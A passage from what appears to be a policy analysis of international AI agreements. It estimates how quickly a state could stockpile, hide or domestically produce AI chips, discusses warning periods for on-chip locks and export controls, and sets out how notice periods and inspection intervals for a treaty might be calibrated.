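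Smaller hidden clusters are more plausible. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s. Below that size, a data centre's cooling equipment starts to look like a hospital's or hotel's. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried.

Such a stock would stay useful for several years. Another Institute for Progress analysis found that companies have kept using older generations of AI chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. As of December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Chips that a state bought in 2025 could therefore remain useful until about 2029, when Chinese memory production should be much larger.

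Huawei's stocks of TSMC dies and Korean memory show that a company can stockpile the parts for AI chips, although *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that state-of-the-art chips are hard to stockpile. A stockpile falls behind as better chips appear, but it would fall behind more slowly under an agreement that froze the frontier.

### Controls that arrive with warning

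Chinese companies have repeatedly stocked up when they had warning of export controls. They rushed to buy Samsung's HBM in December 2024. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT also bought years' worth of tools that year because it expected to be added to the Entity List. As of September 2025, it still wasn't on the list.

On-chip locks would give much more warning than that, five and a half to eight years by the estimates Ansari cites. A government that started preparing in late 2026 would have until sometime between 2032 and 2034. Epoch AI's optimistic case for Huawei's output falls well before then.

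Special chips for a treaty would also take time to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chips that could run AI models but not train them would need at least two years of development and testing before mass production could begin. A state could buy ordinary accelerators during that time.

Tighter controls might make a government prepare harder. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which very strict export controls speed up a rival's own innovation, while lax controls let the rival keep evading them. China's record fits both predictions. Huawei smuggled parts when enforcement was weak, and Beijing is now supporting CXMT's HBM partly because foreign supply has become unreliable. But China was already investing heavily in chips before 2020, so it is hard to tell how much the controls added to its effort.

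The warning would also help other countries, which could restrict chipmaking tools, trace existing chips and watch new fabs while the locks were still in development. They would gain most from controls on equipment that China still can't make well, such as immersion scanners.

### What published proposals assume

Proposals for AI agreements rarely estimate how long a departing state would need to make its own chips. The closest is Belfield's estimate, quoted by Ansari, that Chinese self-sufficiency would take "years if not decades". That is reasonable for a supply that rivals Nvidia's, but too long for enough chips to build a single large cluster. Belfield also calls the diversion of chips to China "relatively small and insignificant", which is hard to accept given Epoch AI's estimate that a third of China's computing power was smuggled.

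Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that countries give four months' notice before they withdraw. The figure is based on how long a country outside the agreement would need to build a data centre if it already had enough chips for a training run at the limit. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, while the fastest planned site of a gigawatt or more will take 12 months. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that Finke cites.

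The Chinese case suggests that this notice would be long enough if a state had to make its own chips. At Epoch AI's full estimate for 2026, Huawei makes about 290,000 H100-equivalents in four months, a fifth of what Colossus 2 contains, so filling a site of that size would take far longer than the notice period. If the state already had the chips, the time needed would depend on construction, as Finke assumes.

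Nuclear inspectors use such estimates more systematically. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear material every one, three or twelve months, depending on the type. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), it chooses intervals short enough to discover a diversion before a state could finish a weapon.

An AI agreement could base its inspections on how quickly a state can make enough unlocked chips. With a cap of 10²⁷ operations, inspectors would need to visit China's fabs more often than every four months, and with a cap of 10²⁵ they would have to be there permanently. These intervals would need regular revision because China's chip production is growing quickly. Critics say the intervals for nuclear inspections are out of date because modern equipment enriches uranium much faster.
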